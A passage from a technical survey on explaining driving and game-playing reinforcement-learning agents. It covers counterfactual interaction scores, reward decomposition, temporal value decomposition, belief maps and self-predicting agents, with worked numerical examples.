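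The score compares a car's motion over the next few seconds with how it would move if the ego vehicle were absent. Isele, who later worked on the left-turn system, had already used this comparison in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), in a planner for merging into tight gaps. The planner predicts how a driver would behave without the ego vehicle and attributes any deviation from that prediction to the ego vehicle. This assumption can be wrong, since the driver may be braking for another car further ahead, but Isele considers it a useful approximation.

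### Two forecasts for every road user

Li and colleagues use two predictors, each with its own graph encoder and a small network that outputs the road users' future positions. They train the first on simulated traffic without the ego vehicle and then freeze its weights, so it never learns from reactions to the ego vehicle. The second starts from the first one's weights and continues training on traffic that includes the ego vehicle.

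In a simulator, the researchers can make this comparison directly by running the traffic without the car, whereas nobody can record a real junction both with and without the same car at the same moment.

Even so, the first forecast doesn't fully describe a world without the ego vehicle, because it starts from how other drivers have already behaved around it. Suppose a driver has slowed from 9 to 4 m/s to let the ego vehicle turn. The frozen predictor's training data included no drivers braking for the ego vehicle, but its forecast still starts from the slowed car. The score therefore reflects the influence the ego vehicle may still have, and leaves out much of the influence it has already had.

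### From two forecasts to one number

Each forecast is a Gaussian distribution over future paths. Its mean is μ₁ with the ego vehicle and μ₂ without it. Li and colleagues compare the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For Gaussians in d dimensions with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

D = ½ · [tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) − d + (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁)].

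The model gives both forecasts the same fixed variance σ² in every direction. The trace, tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁), then equals d and cancels the −d, while the two determinants are equal, so the logarithm is zero. What remains is

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²).

Since σ is the same for everyone, Li and colleagues drop the constant and define the score as ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², the sum of the squared distances between the two mean paths. For a car approaching the junction at 9 m/s, the forecasts might look like this:

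| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position without the ego vehicle | 9 m | 18 m | 27 m |
| Position with the ego vehicle | 8 m | 14 m | 18 m |
| Squared difference | 1 | 16 | 81 |

The score is 1 + 16 + 81 = 98. If σ were 1 metre, the KL divergence would be 49. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian scores zero if both forecasts keep it at 0 metres. If the predictors disagreed by 0.2 metres at each step, it would score 0.12.

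The last position contributes 81 of the 98 points, so the score depends heavily on the part of the path that is hardest to predict. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a driver who speeds up to close the gap, reaching 10, 22 and 36 metres, also scores 98. Isele simulated drivers who do this when another car tries to merge. The score alone can't distinguish them from drivers who make room, so the policy has to rely on its other inputs, such as the inferred intention.

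*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer et al., 2025) tested how well counterfactual measures agree with human judgement. Five annotators each looked at 1,000 pairs of real driving scenes and chose the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on these choices then ranked the remaining scenes. Simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest road user, had a rank correlation below 0.3 with the model's ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

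Counterfactual measures did much better, but their results depended on how the researchers compared forecasts. In one test, they compared forecasts with an agent removed and forecasts with its recent movements replaced by other typical ones. The correlation was 0.68 with the distance between mean paths, 0.77 with the KL divergence and 0.81 with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

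This result may not count against a score based on mean paths, because the predictor in that test gave ten possible futures for each agent and the plain distance ignored their probabilities. For single Gaussians with equal covariance, the squared Wasserstein distance is exactly ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². Ding and colleagues also lost little by using one future instead of ten (0.79 instead of 0.81). The formula is therefore reasonable for ranking scenes, but a single mean path is riskier for driving. If a driver will either stop or continue, the average is a partial slowdown that the driver will almost certainly not perform.

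### How the score affects training

The policy receives the interaction scores, the observations, and the inferred traits and intentions, but not the forecast paths. This makes the scores a routed output.

The scores also weight the loss of the predictor that includes the ego vehicle:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · ‖μ₁ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where n is the number of road users, wᵢ is the score of road user i and xᵢ is the path that this road user actually took. The aim is to predict most accurately the road users with whom the ego vehicle may have to negotiate.

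The weakness of this loss is that each weight comes from the same forecast whose error it multiplies. Suppose that a driver brakes as in the table, but the predictor forecasts almost no reaction and puts the car at 9, 18 and 26 metres. The score is 1 and the squared error is 1 + 16 + 64 = 81, so the driver contributes 1 × 81 = 81 to the loss. A much better forecast of 8, 14 and 19 metres has a score of 81 and a squared error of 1, so it also contributes 81, even though it misses the final position by one metre instead of eight. If the predictor forecasts no reaction at all, the weight is zero and training on this loss does not correct the error.

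If training treats the weight as a constant, the correction to the final position is proportional to the weight times the error. This is 1 × 8 for the bad forecast and 81 × 1 for the good one, so the good forecast gets a correction about ten times as strong. If the gradient also flows through the weight, training can reduce the loss by lowering the score, so it pushes the bad forecast's final position from 26 towards 27 metres, further from the true 18. Li and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

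Several things make a permanent error less likely. Small prediction errors keep most scores above zero. All vehicles share one predictor, so it can learn about yielding from drivers with higher scores, and its encoder also learns from the trait and intention labels. But Li and colleagues do not address the problem. One remedy would be to compute the training weight from the path the driver actually took, as ‖x − μ₂‖², which gives 98 in the example however bad the forecast is.

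### Effects on driving

Li and colleagues added the components to their system one at a time. They first added trajectory prediction, with equal weights for all road users, to a version that already inferred traits and intentions. The car completed more turns, had fewer collisions and timeouts, and inferred traits and intentions more accurately. They explain that learning to predict paths improves the encoder because a driver's path contains subtle clues to the driver's traits.

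Giving the policy the scores improved its driving further. Weighting the prediction loss by the scores worked better than weighting all road users equally, so on average the benefit of weighting outweighed its weakness. But an average can hide a few drivers whose reactions the predictor repeatedly gets wrong, and each variant had only three training runs.

The researchers then raised the share of aggressive drivers from 50 per cent in training to 70 or 90 per cent in testing. Because of how the simulator assigns intentions, this reduced the share of drivers willing to yield from 50 per cent to 34 and 18 per cent. Inferring traits and intentions substantially raised the completion rate in every mix, and trajectory prediction raised it further. The interaction scores helped more as the share of aggressive drivers grew. Without trait inference, many failures at 90 per cent were timeouts, because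 the policy could not identify the few drivers who would let it through.

These tests changed how often each type of driver appeared, but all the types were familiar from training, so the results show little about drivers who behave in new ways. In another test, a policy trained at the four-way junction did about as well at a T-junction as a policy trained at the T-junction. This is encouraging, but the T-junction was simpler. It had no pedestrians, and its conservative drivers always yielded while its aggressive ones never did.

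### Reading the scores in one scene

Li and colleagues interpret four moments from one left turn to show how the outputs explain a decision. At first, a conservative driver already in the area where the paths cross has a low score because the car will continue whatever the ego vehicle does. Another conservative driver, approaching from the left, has a high score because the two forecasts differ clearly. Two aggressive drivers have stopped for pedestrians, and their scores are low, though prediction errors keep them above zero.

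In the second and third moments, the aggressive drivers' scores are still low. These scores, together with the positions and speeds, indicate that the ego vehicle can turn without negotiating with them. By the fourth moment, the ego vehicle has crossed the junction, and the score of the driver from the left has dropped because the ego vehicle no longer affects that car.

The interpretation is plausible, but it shows that low scores can support opposite actions. The car in the crossing area and the cars held up by pedestrians all have low scores, yet the first is a reason to wait, while the others leave the way clear. A passenger who saw only the scores could not tell these cases apart.

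It is also only an interpretation of a single scene that the researchers chose. They relabelled drivers' inferred states but never changed a score. The ablation shows that access to the scores across training and use helps a policy, but not that the score of the driver from the left caused this turn, since the policy also received that car's movements and inferred intention.

Overwriting one score in a frozen scene would also be harder to interpret than overwriting a trait. Relabelling a driver as aggressive should make the car more cautious, but a higher score could mean either that the driver will brake or that they will speed up. Testing causal faithfulness would first require specifying what the policy should do with a higher score, given everything else in the scene.

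### Influence on others is not importance

A high score is easy to misread as a sign that a road user matters to the ego vehicle's decision. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that influence runs both ways, and that only a few road users affect the vehicle's plan. Measuring each direction requires a different counterfactual:

| Quantity | What to change | What to observe |
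|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle's influence on a road user | Remove the ego vehicle | The road user's path |
| A road user's influence on the ego vehicle | Remove the road user | The ego vehicle's path |
| A road user's importance to the decision | Remove or alter road users, singly and together | Whether a different action becomes better |

The interaction score measures only how much the ego vehicle influences other road users, not how much they influence it. Pedestrians in the simulator always have the right of way, so their scores are very small, even though the ego vehicle has to stop for them. A pedestrian can also be important without changing the ego vehicle's path. If two people are on the crossing, each is a sufficient reason to wait, but the ego vehicle would still wait if either one were removed.

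The same confusion affects the prediction loss. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* notes that a wrong forecast may be harmless when the other car is veering away but catastrophic when it crosses the ego vehicle's path. A loss weighted by the ego vehicle's influence gives pedestrians almost no weight, even when they are about to step in front of it. This may do little harm in a simulator where pedestrians mostly walk at constant speed, but real pedestrians hesitate, run and turn back.

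When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed road users to test attention weights, they measured the second quantity. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) reports a related experiment with a different influence score, in which the autonomous car's path was predicted from only the highest-scoring vehicles in a scene. This worked better than using the nearest vehicles when up to four were kept, but worse when more were kept. An influence score can therefore help find the vehicles that matter, but it doesn't measure their importance.

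### Changing the plan instead of removing the car

Tolstaya and colleagues derive their score from conditional behaviour prediction. Their model forecasts another driver's path twice, once without information about the ego vehicle's future and once given a particular future path for it. The KL divergence between the two forecasts measures how much that path influences the other driver. Averaging this divergence over the paths the ego vehicle might take gives the mutual information between the two vehicles' futures. This average is symmetric, so unlike the score of Li and colleagues, it can't show which driver influences the other.

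The version for a particular path is more directly useful for making a decision, because the left-turning car is already at the junction and needs to know how others will react if it goes or waits. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) built a planner that considers five possible manoeuvres and forecasts the reactions to each. In 30 simulated lane-change scenes, replacing these forecasts with ones that ignored the car's plan lowered the driving score by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress. The same change made almost no difference on a broader set of difficult scenes. Knowing how others will react seems to matter mostly when the car must get another driver to make room.

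The size of a KL divergence has no obvious meaning by itself. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, reports a divergence above 10 for 73 per cent of vehicle pairs in the interactive part of the dataset and 48 per cent in the standard part. A display that showed "influence: 10" would also need to show what values are normal.

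A more serious problem is that cars in recorded traffic can move alike without influencing each other. The model used by Tolstaya and colleagues, which could not distinguish correlation from causation, gave a high score to two cars slowing side by side for the same traffic light. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn that conditional prediction can therefore exaggerate how much a car's plan will influence others, and argue for treating the plan as an intervention.

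In the left turn example, human drivers mostly turn after the oncoming driver has begun to yield, so turning and yielding occur together in recordings. A model trained on these recordings may predict that the oncoming driver will yield if the car turns, even though the yielding came first. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by training one predictor on traffic from which they had actually removed the ego vehicle. Their other predictor still learns from the situations the current policy creates, so the score can change as the policy changes.

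### Influence as a reward

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar measure to train agents rather than explain them. An agent considers other actions it could have taken and estimates how another agent would have responded to each. The influence of its actual action is the KL divergence between the other agent's response to that action and its average response. If the other agent steps aside with probability 0.9 after the actual action and 0.5 on average, the influence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. This influence is added to the agent's task reward.

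In a game about cleaning a river and collecting apples, one agent trained this way learned to move only when apples were available, so its movements signaled the presence of apples that other agents couldn't see. Groups with such agents collected more reward than groups trained on the task alone.

But Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways. A car rewarded for influence could earn that reward by cutting in and forcing others to brake. The left-turning car has no such incentive because its reward doesn't include the interaction score.

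### Undoing a single action

Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, ask the narrower question of whether a driver would have acted differently if another driver had not taken a particular action. Working from a recording of the event, their method first simulates the actions the driver could have taken and estimates how much the driver valued factors such as speed, a safe distance and staying in lane at that moment. To make this estimate, it gives the highest rewards to the actions whose outcomes most resemble what happened, then uses linear regression to find the weights on these factors that best reproduce those rewards.

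The method then plans for the driver in two simulated worlds, one that matches the recording and one in which the second driver never takes the action in question and carries on as before. If the best plans differ by more than a threshold, the method reports a causal link. The link and the estimated values can be combined into a sentence, for example that one car's overtaking caused another to slow down because its driver prioritised safety. This is easier to understand than a score of 98 because it includes the action, the reaction and a motive.

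Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from the HighD motorway dataset. Each scene contained two cars close together in one lane and several unrelated cars. The researchers assumed that any two cars following each other closely influenced each other, and counted these pairs as the true links. The method found up to 83.5 per cent of the true links. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that were correct, was 0.768. One variant of their earlier method scored higher.

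In another scene, where a lane forks, the method reported an interaction that probably occurred. But in both simulated worlds, the planned action made a car veer off the road. The researchers attribute this to undefined behaviour at the fork and a reward that didn't include following the lane. An evaluation that counted only correctly reported interactions would have recorded this case as a success.

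## Can an agent show which expected outcomes favour an action?

A passenger could learn from an interaction score that an oncoming driver will react, but not why the car prefers waiting to going. In many agents, that preference comes from comparing Q-values, and a single value such as 4.5 for "go" doesn't show whether the drawback is a small risk of disaster or a slow, uncomfortable turn. Researchers have found ways to separate the components of this value by type of reward, time, future state, or any other quantity that people can name and measure.

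### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Most reward functions, including the driving reward described earlier, are sums, but the learning algorithm normally receives only the total. In reward decomposition, it receives each part separately. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues let programmers annotate a program with named reward types and used these to explain its learned decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that before this work, researchers had considered splitting rewards only as a way to speed up learning.

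If the reward is a sum of parts, R = Σ R_c, then for any fixed policy π the Q-value is the sum of the parts' Q-values:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a).

This follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Each Q_c^π counts only the rewards of type c. Suppose that the car is rolling towards the junction and can either go or brake:

| | Progress | Collision | Comfort | Q-value |
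|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | +6 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake | +3 | −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

The agent adds up each row and takes the action with the higher total, so it brakes. The parts therefore determine the action. If an engineer overwrote the −5 with −1, going would be worth 5 and the car would go. The parts are causally faithful by construction, but only for the final addition. They don't show how the network arrived at −5.

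### Every part must assume the same future

The formula holds only if all the parts refer to the same policy. Training can easily break this condition, because Q-learning updates each estimate by assuming that the agent will take the best action in the next state, and the best action for one part may be poor for another.

Suppose that continuing in the next state is worth +8 for progress and −7 for collisions, while stopping is worth +2 and 0. Continuing is worth 1 in total and stopping is worth 2, so the agent will stop, and the correct values for the two parts are +2 and 0. Maximising each part separately would instead take the progress value from continuing and the collision value from stopping. These add up to +8, which is wrong because the car cannot both continue and stop.

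An algorithm called HRA (hybrid reward architecture), designed for faster learning, has this flaw. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared it with decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. At each update, drQ first finds the action with the highest total,

a⁺ = argmax Σ Q_c(s′, a′),

and then moves every part towards r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺). Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when the agent stores its values in a table, this rule converges to an optimal policy and to the correct value of each part. With neural networks the proof no longer applies, but in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the learned parts ended up almost exactly right. HRA's parts were far off.

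HRA also played badly. On the square just below the treasure, its agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ended. The decomposed values showed why. Stepping onto the treasure ends the episode, so the agent can't then collect any gold. For every other move, the gold value was calculated as if the agent would go on to collect the gold, and the treasure value as if it would still take the treasure.

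Predicted outcomes can also differ from those of the finished agent when an algorithm learns the value of the policy it follows during training, which includes random actions for exploration. The predicted collision risk for a car trained this way would include the risk from random swerves that the finished car no longer makes.

### Comparing two actions

The reward difference explanation subtracts the parts of one action from those of another:

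Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Braking differs from going by −3 for progress, +4.5 for collisions and −1 for comfort. These differences add up to 0.5, the gap between the two Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues show these differences in a bar chart with one bar per reward type.

A chart with many bars is hard to read, and the reward for agents that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten parts. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to the smallest set of favourable differences whose sum is greater than d, the total of the differences against the chosen action. Here d = 3 + 1 = 4. The collision difference is 4.5, so lower collision risk alone outweighs both disadvantages.

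The explanation also includes the objections that make these reasons necessary. To find them, the method adds up the advantages from all the chosen reasons except the smallest, then selects the fewest objections that together exceed this total, preferring larger ones. Here the collision difference is the only chosen reason, so the total is zero and the method selects just the larger objection, lost progress. The explanation is therefore that the car brakes because the lower risk of a collision outweighs the loss of progress.

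The explanation depends on how the designers divided the reward. If they had split collisions into those with cars (+2.5) and those with pedestrians (+2), neither difference would exceed 4 alone, so the explanation would need both. Without the pedestrian part, the remaining advantage of 2.5 would be outweighed by lost progress, at 3, which is enough to show that both reasons are necessary. The Q-values and the action would be the same as before, but the explanation would contain two reasons to brake instead of one.

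*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used such differences for a robot arm that picks up objects by shape and colour, and gave them to a language model that answered questions about the arm's choices. In one scene the arm preferred a blue cube to a red one, with total scores of 1.073 and 0.762. The blue cube scored 0.54 higher for colour but 0.229 lower for shape (0.516 against 0.745). The paper gives the shape difference as −0.279, which can't be right because the two differences would then not add up to the difference between the totals. Anyone can run this check on a decomposition. The shape scores are also odd because both objects are cubes. The gap may be a prediction error, or the network may predict that one cube is easier to grasp, in which case "shape" is an incomplete name for what that score measures.

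### Faults that the parts revealed

So far, reward decomposition has been most convincing as a debugging tool. In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also receives shaping rewards, which are small bonuses and penalties that guide it towards a good landing, such as a bonus for slowing down or staying close to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a state near the pad in which a well-trained agent fired its main engine. The minimal explanation contained only the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. They found the same pattern in most other decisions and concluded that the shaping rewards dominated the policy.

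That is a useful warning to a designer, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores crashes. A Q-value measures the expected return if the agent follows its usual policy from the next step on, and a competent agent that leaves the engine off now can fire it a moment later. The risk of crashing is then nearly the same for both actions and cancels out when one Q-value is subtracted from the other, however large the penalty is.

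In a second fault, which was harder to dispute, an HRA agent expected large positive totals from rewards that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Nobody would have noticed this error in a single Q-value that combined all the rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and the error grew because Q-learning uses its own estimates as targets.

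*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extended the method to actor-critic algorithms, which can handle continuous actions such as steering angles, and added a measure of how much each reward part influences decisions. The link between explanation and action is weaker in these algorithms because a critic network learns the values, while a separate actor network, trained with the critic's help, chooses the actions. Overwriting the collision part in a finished agent would not change its actions, because the actor uses the critic only during training.

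Reward decomposition is still a standard method. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) puts it first among its methods for explaining reinforcement learning. Researchers have studied whether the method's bar charts help people in experiments with human participants.

### When the agent expects its rewards

Even a Q-value for collisions alone doesn't show whether the danger is one second away or ten. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down one of 3.52. Split by time step, the values are:

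| | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

To obtain these numbers, Towers and colleagues replace the network's single output for each action with N + 1 outputs, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything later. A reward five steps away will be four steps away once the agent has moved, so each output is trained to match γ times the neighbouring output in the next state. The agent still chooses actions by the sum of the outputs, so these numbers too help determine the action. Training the network only on the sum did not work, which makes sense because many different sequences have the same sum.

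The researchers used existing Atari agents as teachers and retrained copies of them with the new outputs, so they did not have to train agents from scratch. The copies scored 399 in Breakout (against 387 for the teacher), 1,444 in Space Invaders (against 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (against 2,433). These scores come from one training seed and the copies had extra training, so they aren't evidence of an improvement, but they show no obvious drop in performance. The copies processed about 10 per cent fewer steps per second than their teachers.

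In Space Invaders, one agent predicted rewards every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can hit an alien. The first two predictions were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. Because training had capped each reward at 1, the height of a peak can be read as the probability of a hit. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly earlier if it fired, and afterwards the two forecasts were the same. It expected to fire soon in any case, so the choice affected only how soon it expected the reward.

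For the left-turning car, events would be easier to understand than rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the probability of named events at each future step. The method learns how many times an event will happen within one step, two steps and so on, and then subtracts each total from the next. If the chance of a collision is 3 per cent within two steps and 5 per cent within three, the chance of a collision at the third step is 2 per cent.

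They tested the method on a simulated taxi that must fetch and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempt to move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10, with little chance of refuelling. With 9 units, it showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and a pickup only from step 18. A user can see from the two forecasts that the policy has learned a fuel threshold for refuelling, which no single action would reveal.

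The taxi's world is small enough to compute the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the forecasts against them. The average errors were tiny, but the largest were substantial, especially for actions that the policy did not choose. For drop-offs, the largest error in a predicted probability was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. Errors for unchosen actions matter because every comparison between two actions depends on a forecast for the one not taken, with which the agent usually has less experience.

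### Why values alone cannot reveal the expected future

All these methods add outputs or train extra models. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that one cannot, in general, work out what a finished agent expects to happen from its Q-values, although doing so would be more convenient. They want to explain an action by the future states that the agent expects to follow. This form of explanation is popular, and Saulières counts 16 works that describe expected states and 10 that describe expected rewards.

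The proof uses a small example. From a starting state, an agent can move to an upper or a lower state, with no reward for either move. From either state, it can take an action worth 2 points or one worth 1, and then the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted, so the best possible return is 2 by either route. If two trained agents break ties arbitrarily, one may go up and the other down, yet both assign the starting state a value of 2. The value alone is therefore not enough to tell which route an agent expects to take, and any rule for guessing the route from it will be wrong about one of the two agents.

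Knowing the agent's next action doesn't solve the problem in longer tasks, because later actions may also tie in value. If an extra move led to the example's starting state, that move would also be worth 2, and we couldn't tell from its value which of the two routes the agent would then take.

The argument assumes that the task has more than one optimal policy and that the person seeking the explanation works from the values alone. The second assumption often doesn't hold in practice, because engineers can usually run the agent too. Ruggeri and colleagues trained their forecasting models on fresh experience after the taxi's policy was finished. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which explains a policy for controlling water tanks, runs a simulator forward from the current state and has a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return the parts of the reward separately.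 This splits the expected return by type and by time without retraining the agent. The proof therefore does not rule out every explanation made after training, although Yau and colleagues sometimes describe it that broadly.

But running a policy shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. It stopped drawing cards too early because it had learned to overestimate the chance of going over 21. A simulation with a normal deck would show the true odds, which would not explain the agent's caution. Explaining the mistake requires recording the agent's expectations as they form, which is a strong reason to train auxiliary outputs alongside the policy.

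Yau and colleagues do this with a belief map, H(s, a), which estimates how often the agent will visit each state and take each action there after choosing a in s, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the map receives the matching update:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · (1_{s,a} + γ · H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)).

Here 1_{s,a} adds one visit to the current state and action, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards. If both tables start at zero and each state and action has a fixed reward, the sum of the expected visits multiplied by their rewards equals the Q-value exactly at every stage of training. In the left-turn example with a 95 per cent chance of yielding, the map for going would contain 0.95 visits to "turn completed", worth 10 each, and 0.05 visits to "collision", worth −100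 each. The Q-value is therefore 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and the separate entries distinguish this turn from a slow but safe one.

Unlike most side readouts, the belief map is mathematically related to the values the agent uses. This relationship no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables, because the networks' weights start at random numbers instead of zero. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative for deep networks in simple tasks, but they warn that a deep network's map could misrepresent the agent's intention. The method also suits only tasks with few states, since a map of every possible traffic scene would be impossible to store or read.

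### Computing the Q-value from readable predictions

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) avoids the giant map by predicting only a few quantities that people choose. Its general value functions work like Q-values but add up any measurable feature instead of the reward. For a car, features could include fuel use, metres travelled or seconds spent close to another vehicle. Given features F, the general value function Q_F(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

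An agent could learn such predictions and ignore them. Lin and colleagues prevent this by computing the Q-value from the predictions alone:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a)),

where C is a small neural network called the combining function. The predictions are "self-predictions" because they concern the agent's own future behaviour, which in turn depends on them. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward parts and C simply adds them up.

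The two networks learn from separate losses. The prediction network learns only to forecast the features, and the combining function learns to turn those forecasts into Q-values without changing them, so the reward can't change what the predictions represent. Lin and colleagues also proved that a table-based version converges to an optimal policy if the chosen features carry enough information to represent the values.

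If C were a weighted sum, we could explain a preference by multiplying the difference in each prediction by its weight. When C is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients to find the weights. They move in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the preferred one, and use the average slope of C with respect to each prediction along that line as the prediction's weight.

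For example, suppose that C multiplied predicted progress by predicted comfort. The preferred action scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the rejected one 1 × 1 = 1, a difference of 5. The slope of C with respect to progress equals the comfort value, which averages 1.5 along the line between the two actions' predictions, so progress contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. Comfort contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The contributions always add up to the difference in scores, which is what Lin and colleagues mean by a sound explanation. However, other divisions also add up to 5. Changing progress first and comfort second would attribute 2 to progress and 3 to comfort.

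### How the self-predicting agents performed

Lin and colleagues tested the design on three tasks, with ten training runs for each agent. The tasks were Lunar Lander; Cart Pole, in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track; and Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send soldiers along two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. The agent has thousands of possible actions and receives a reward only at the end of the game.

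They compared their self-predicting agents with two ordinary deep Q-learning agents, one with a plain network and one with the same structure as the self-predicting agent but no training on the features. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all the agents learned about equally fast and reached the same level. In Tug of War, a self-predicting agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with, and did at least as well as the ordinary agents. The agent with the same 17-number bottleneck but no feature training consistently failed to learn. Forcing all information through so few numbers seems to be harmful unless the numbers are trained to represent something useful. By the end of training, the predictions were also fairly accurate when compared with simulations of the agent's actual behaviour.

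Many of the explanations agreed with common sense. When the rocket in Lunar Lander was falling fast and rotating clockwise, the agent preferred the main engine to the left one, which would have sped up the rotation. The predicted chance of a safe landing was enough to explain the preference.

Other explanations exposed flaws. In Cart Pole, when the cart was about to leave the track on the right, the agent correctly pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the situation, and the agent pushed left again, even though the cart was now about to leave on the left. The explanation showed that the agent prioritised the pole's angle, so it had apparently never learned how much the left edge matters.

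In Tug of War, an agent faced an opponent it had not trained against and lost its base in the bottom lane. It had 1,500 units of currency, enough to defend the base, but bought only one building there. The explanation showed that the agent expected a larger purchase to protect the base, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane by saving its money. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to an attack like this in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents. This diagnosis is far more specific than knowing only that the agent lost, though only retraining could confirm it.

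### Mistaken expectations and badly chosen parts

The blackjack and Tug of War agents acted on mistaken expectations, and their explanations reported those expectations correctly. A faithful explanation can therefore give a false picture of the world. If the left-turning car had trained only among drivers who yield, the collision part of its prediction for going would be close to zero. The explanation would correctly show why the car went, but an aggressive driver would hit it. The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers have used value estimates to flag dangerous treatments. To know whether an action is safe, a user has to compare the predictions with what actually happens, including after actions the agent rarely takes.

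Someone also has to choose the reward components. If a designer combines passenger comfort and collisions into one component called "ride quality", no later analysis of its Q-values can separate them. Language models now do some of this work. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) asks a language model to divide a racing agent's reward into a small number of named components. In *TalkToAgent*, one language model writes the code for the components and another checks it. This saves labour, but a name such as "safe overtaking" is informative only to the extent that the code measures what the name describes.

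Reward parts also don't show which observations they depend on. A collision value of −5 doesn't show whether the danger comes from the oncoming car or from a cyclist. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary heatmap doesn't reliably identify these observations. In the Atari game Gopher, where the player protects carrots by filling holes and hitting a gopher, the heatmap for the value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the reward.

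Their remedy is to learn, for each type of reward, a mask that keeps only the areas of the image needed to predict that reward. The masked images led to the same action as the full image 85 per cent of the time in Gopher and 66 per cent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. The rewards in Ms. Pac-Man depend on each other, because the player can eat ghosts only after swallowing an energy pill, and the researchers report that such links make the separate rewards harder to predict. Driving has similar links, since braking hard to avoid one collision may cause another from behind.

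## What happens when a policy must act through named concepts?

Lin and colleagues' self-predicting agents computed every Q-value from a few forecasts that people had chosen. In a concept bottleneck policy, the action also depends only on a short list of readable numbers, but these describe present conditions, such as the colour of the traffic light or the gap to the next oncoming car.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied this design to teams of agents. The first part of each agent's network estimates the concepts ĉ = f(o) from the observation o, and the second part gives each action a the probability π(a | ĉ). Training minimises

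L = L_RL + λ · Σ L_j(c_j, ĉ_j),

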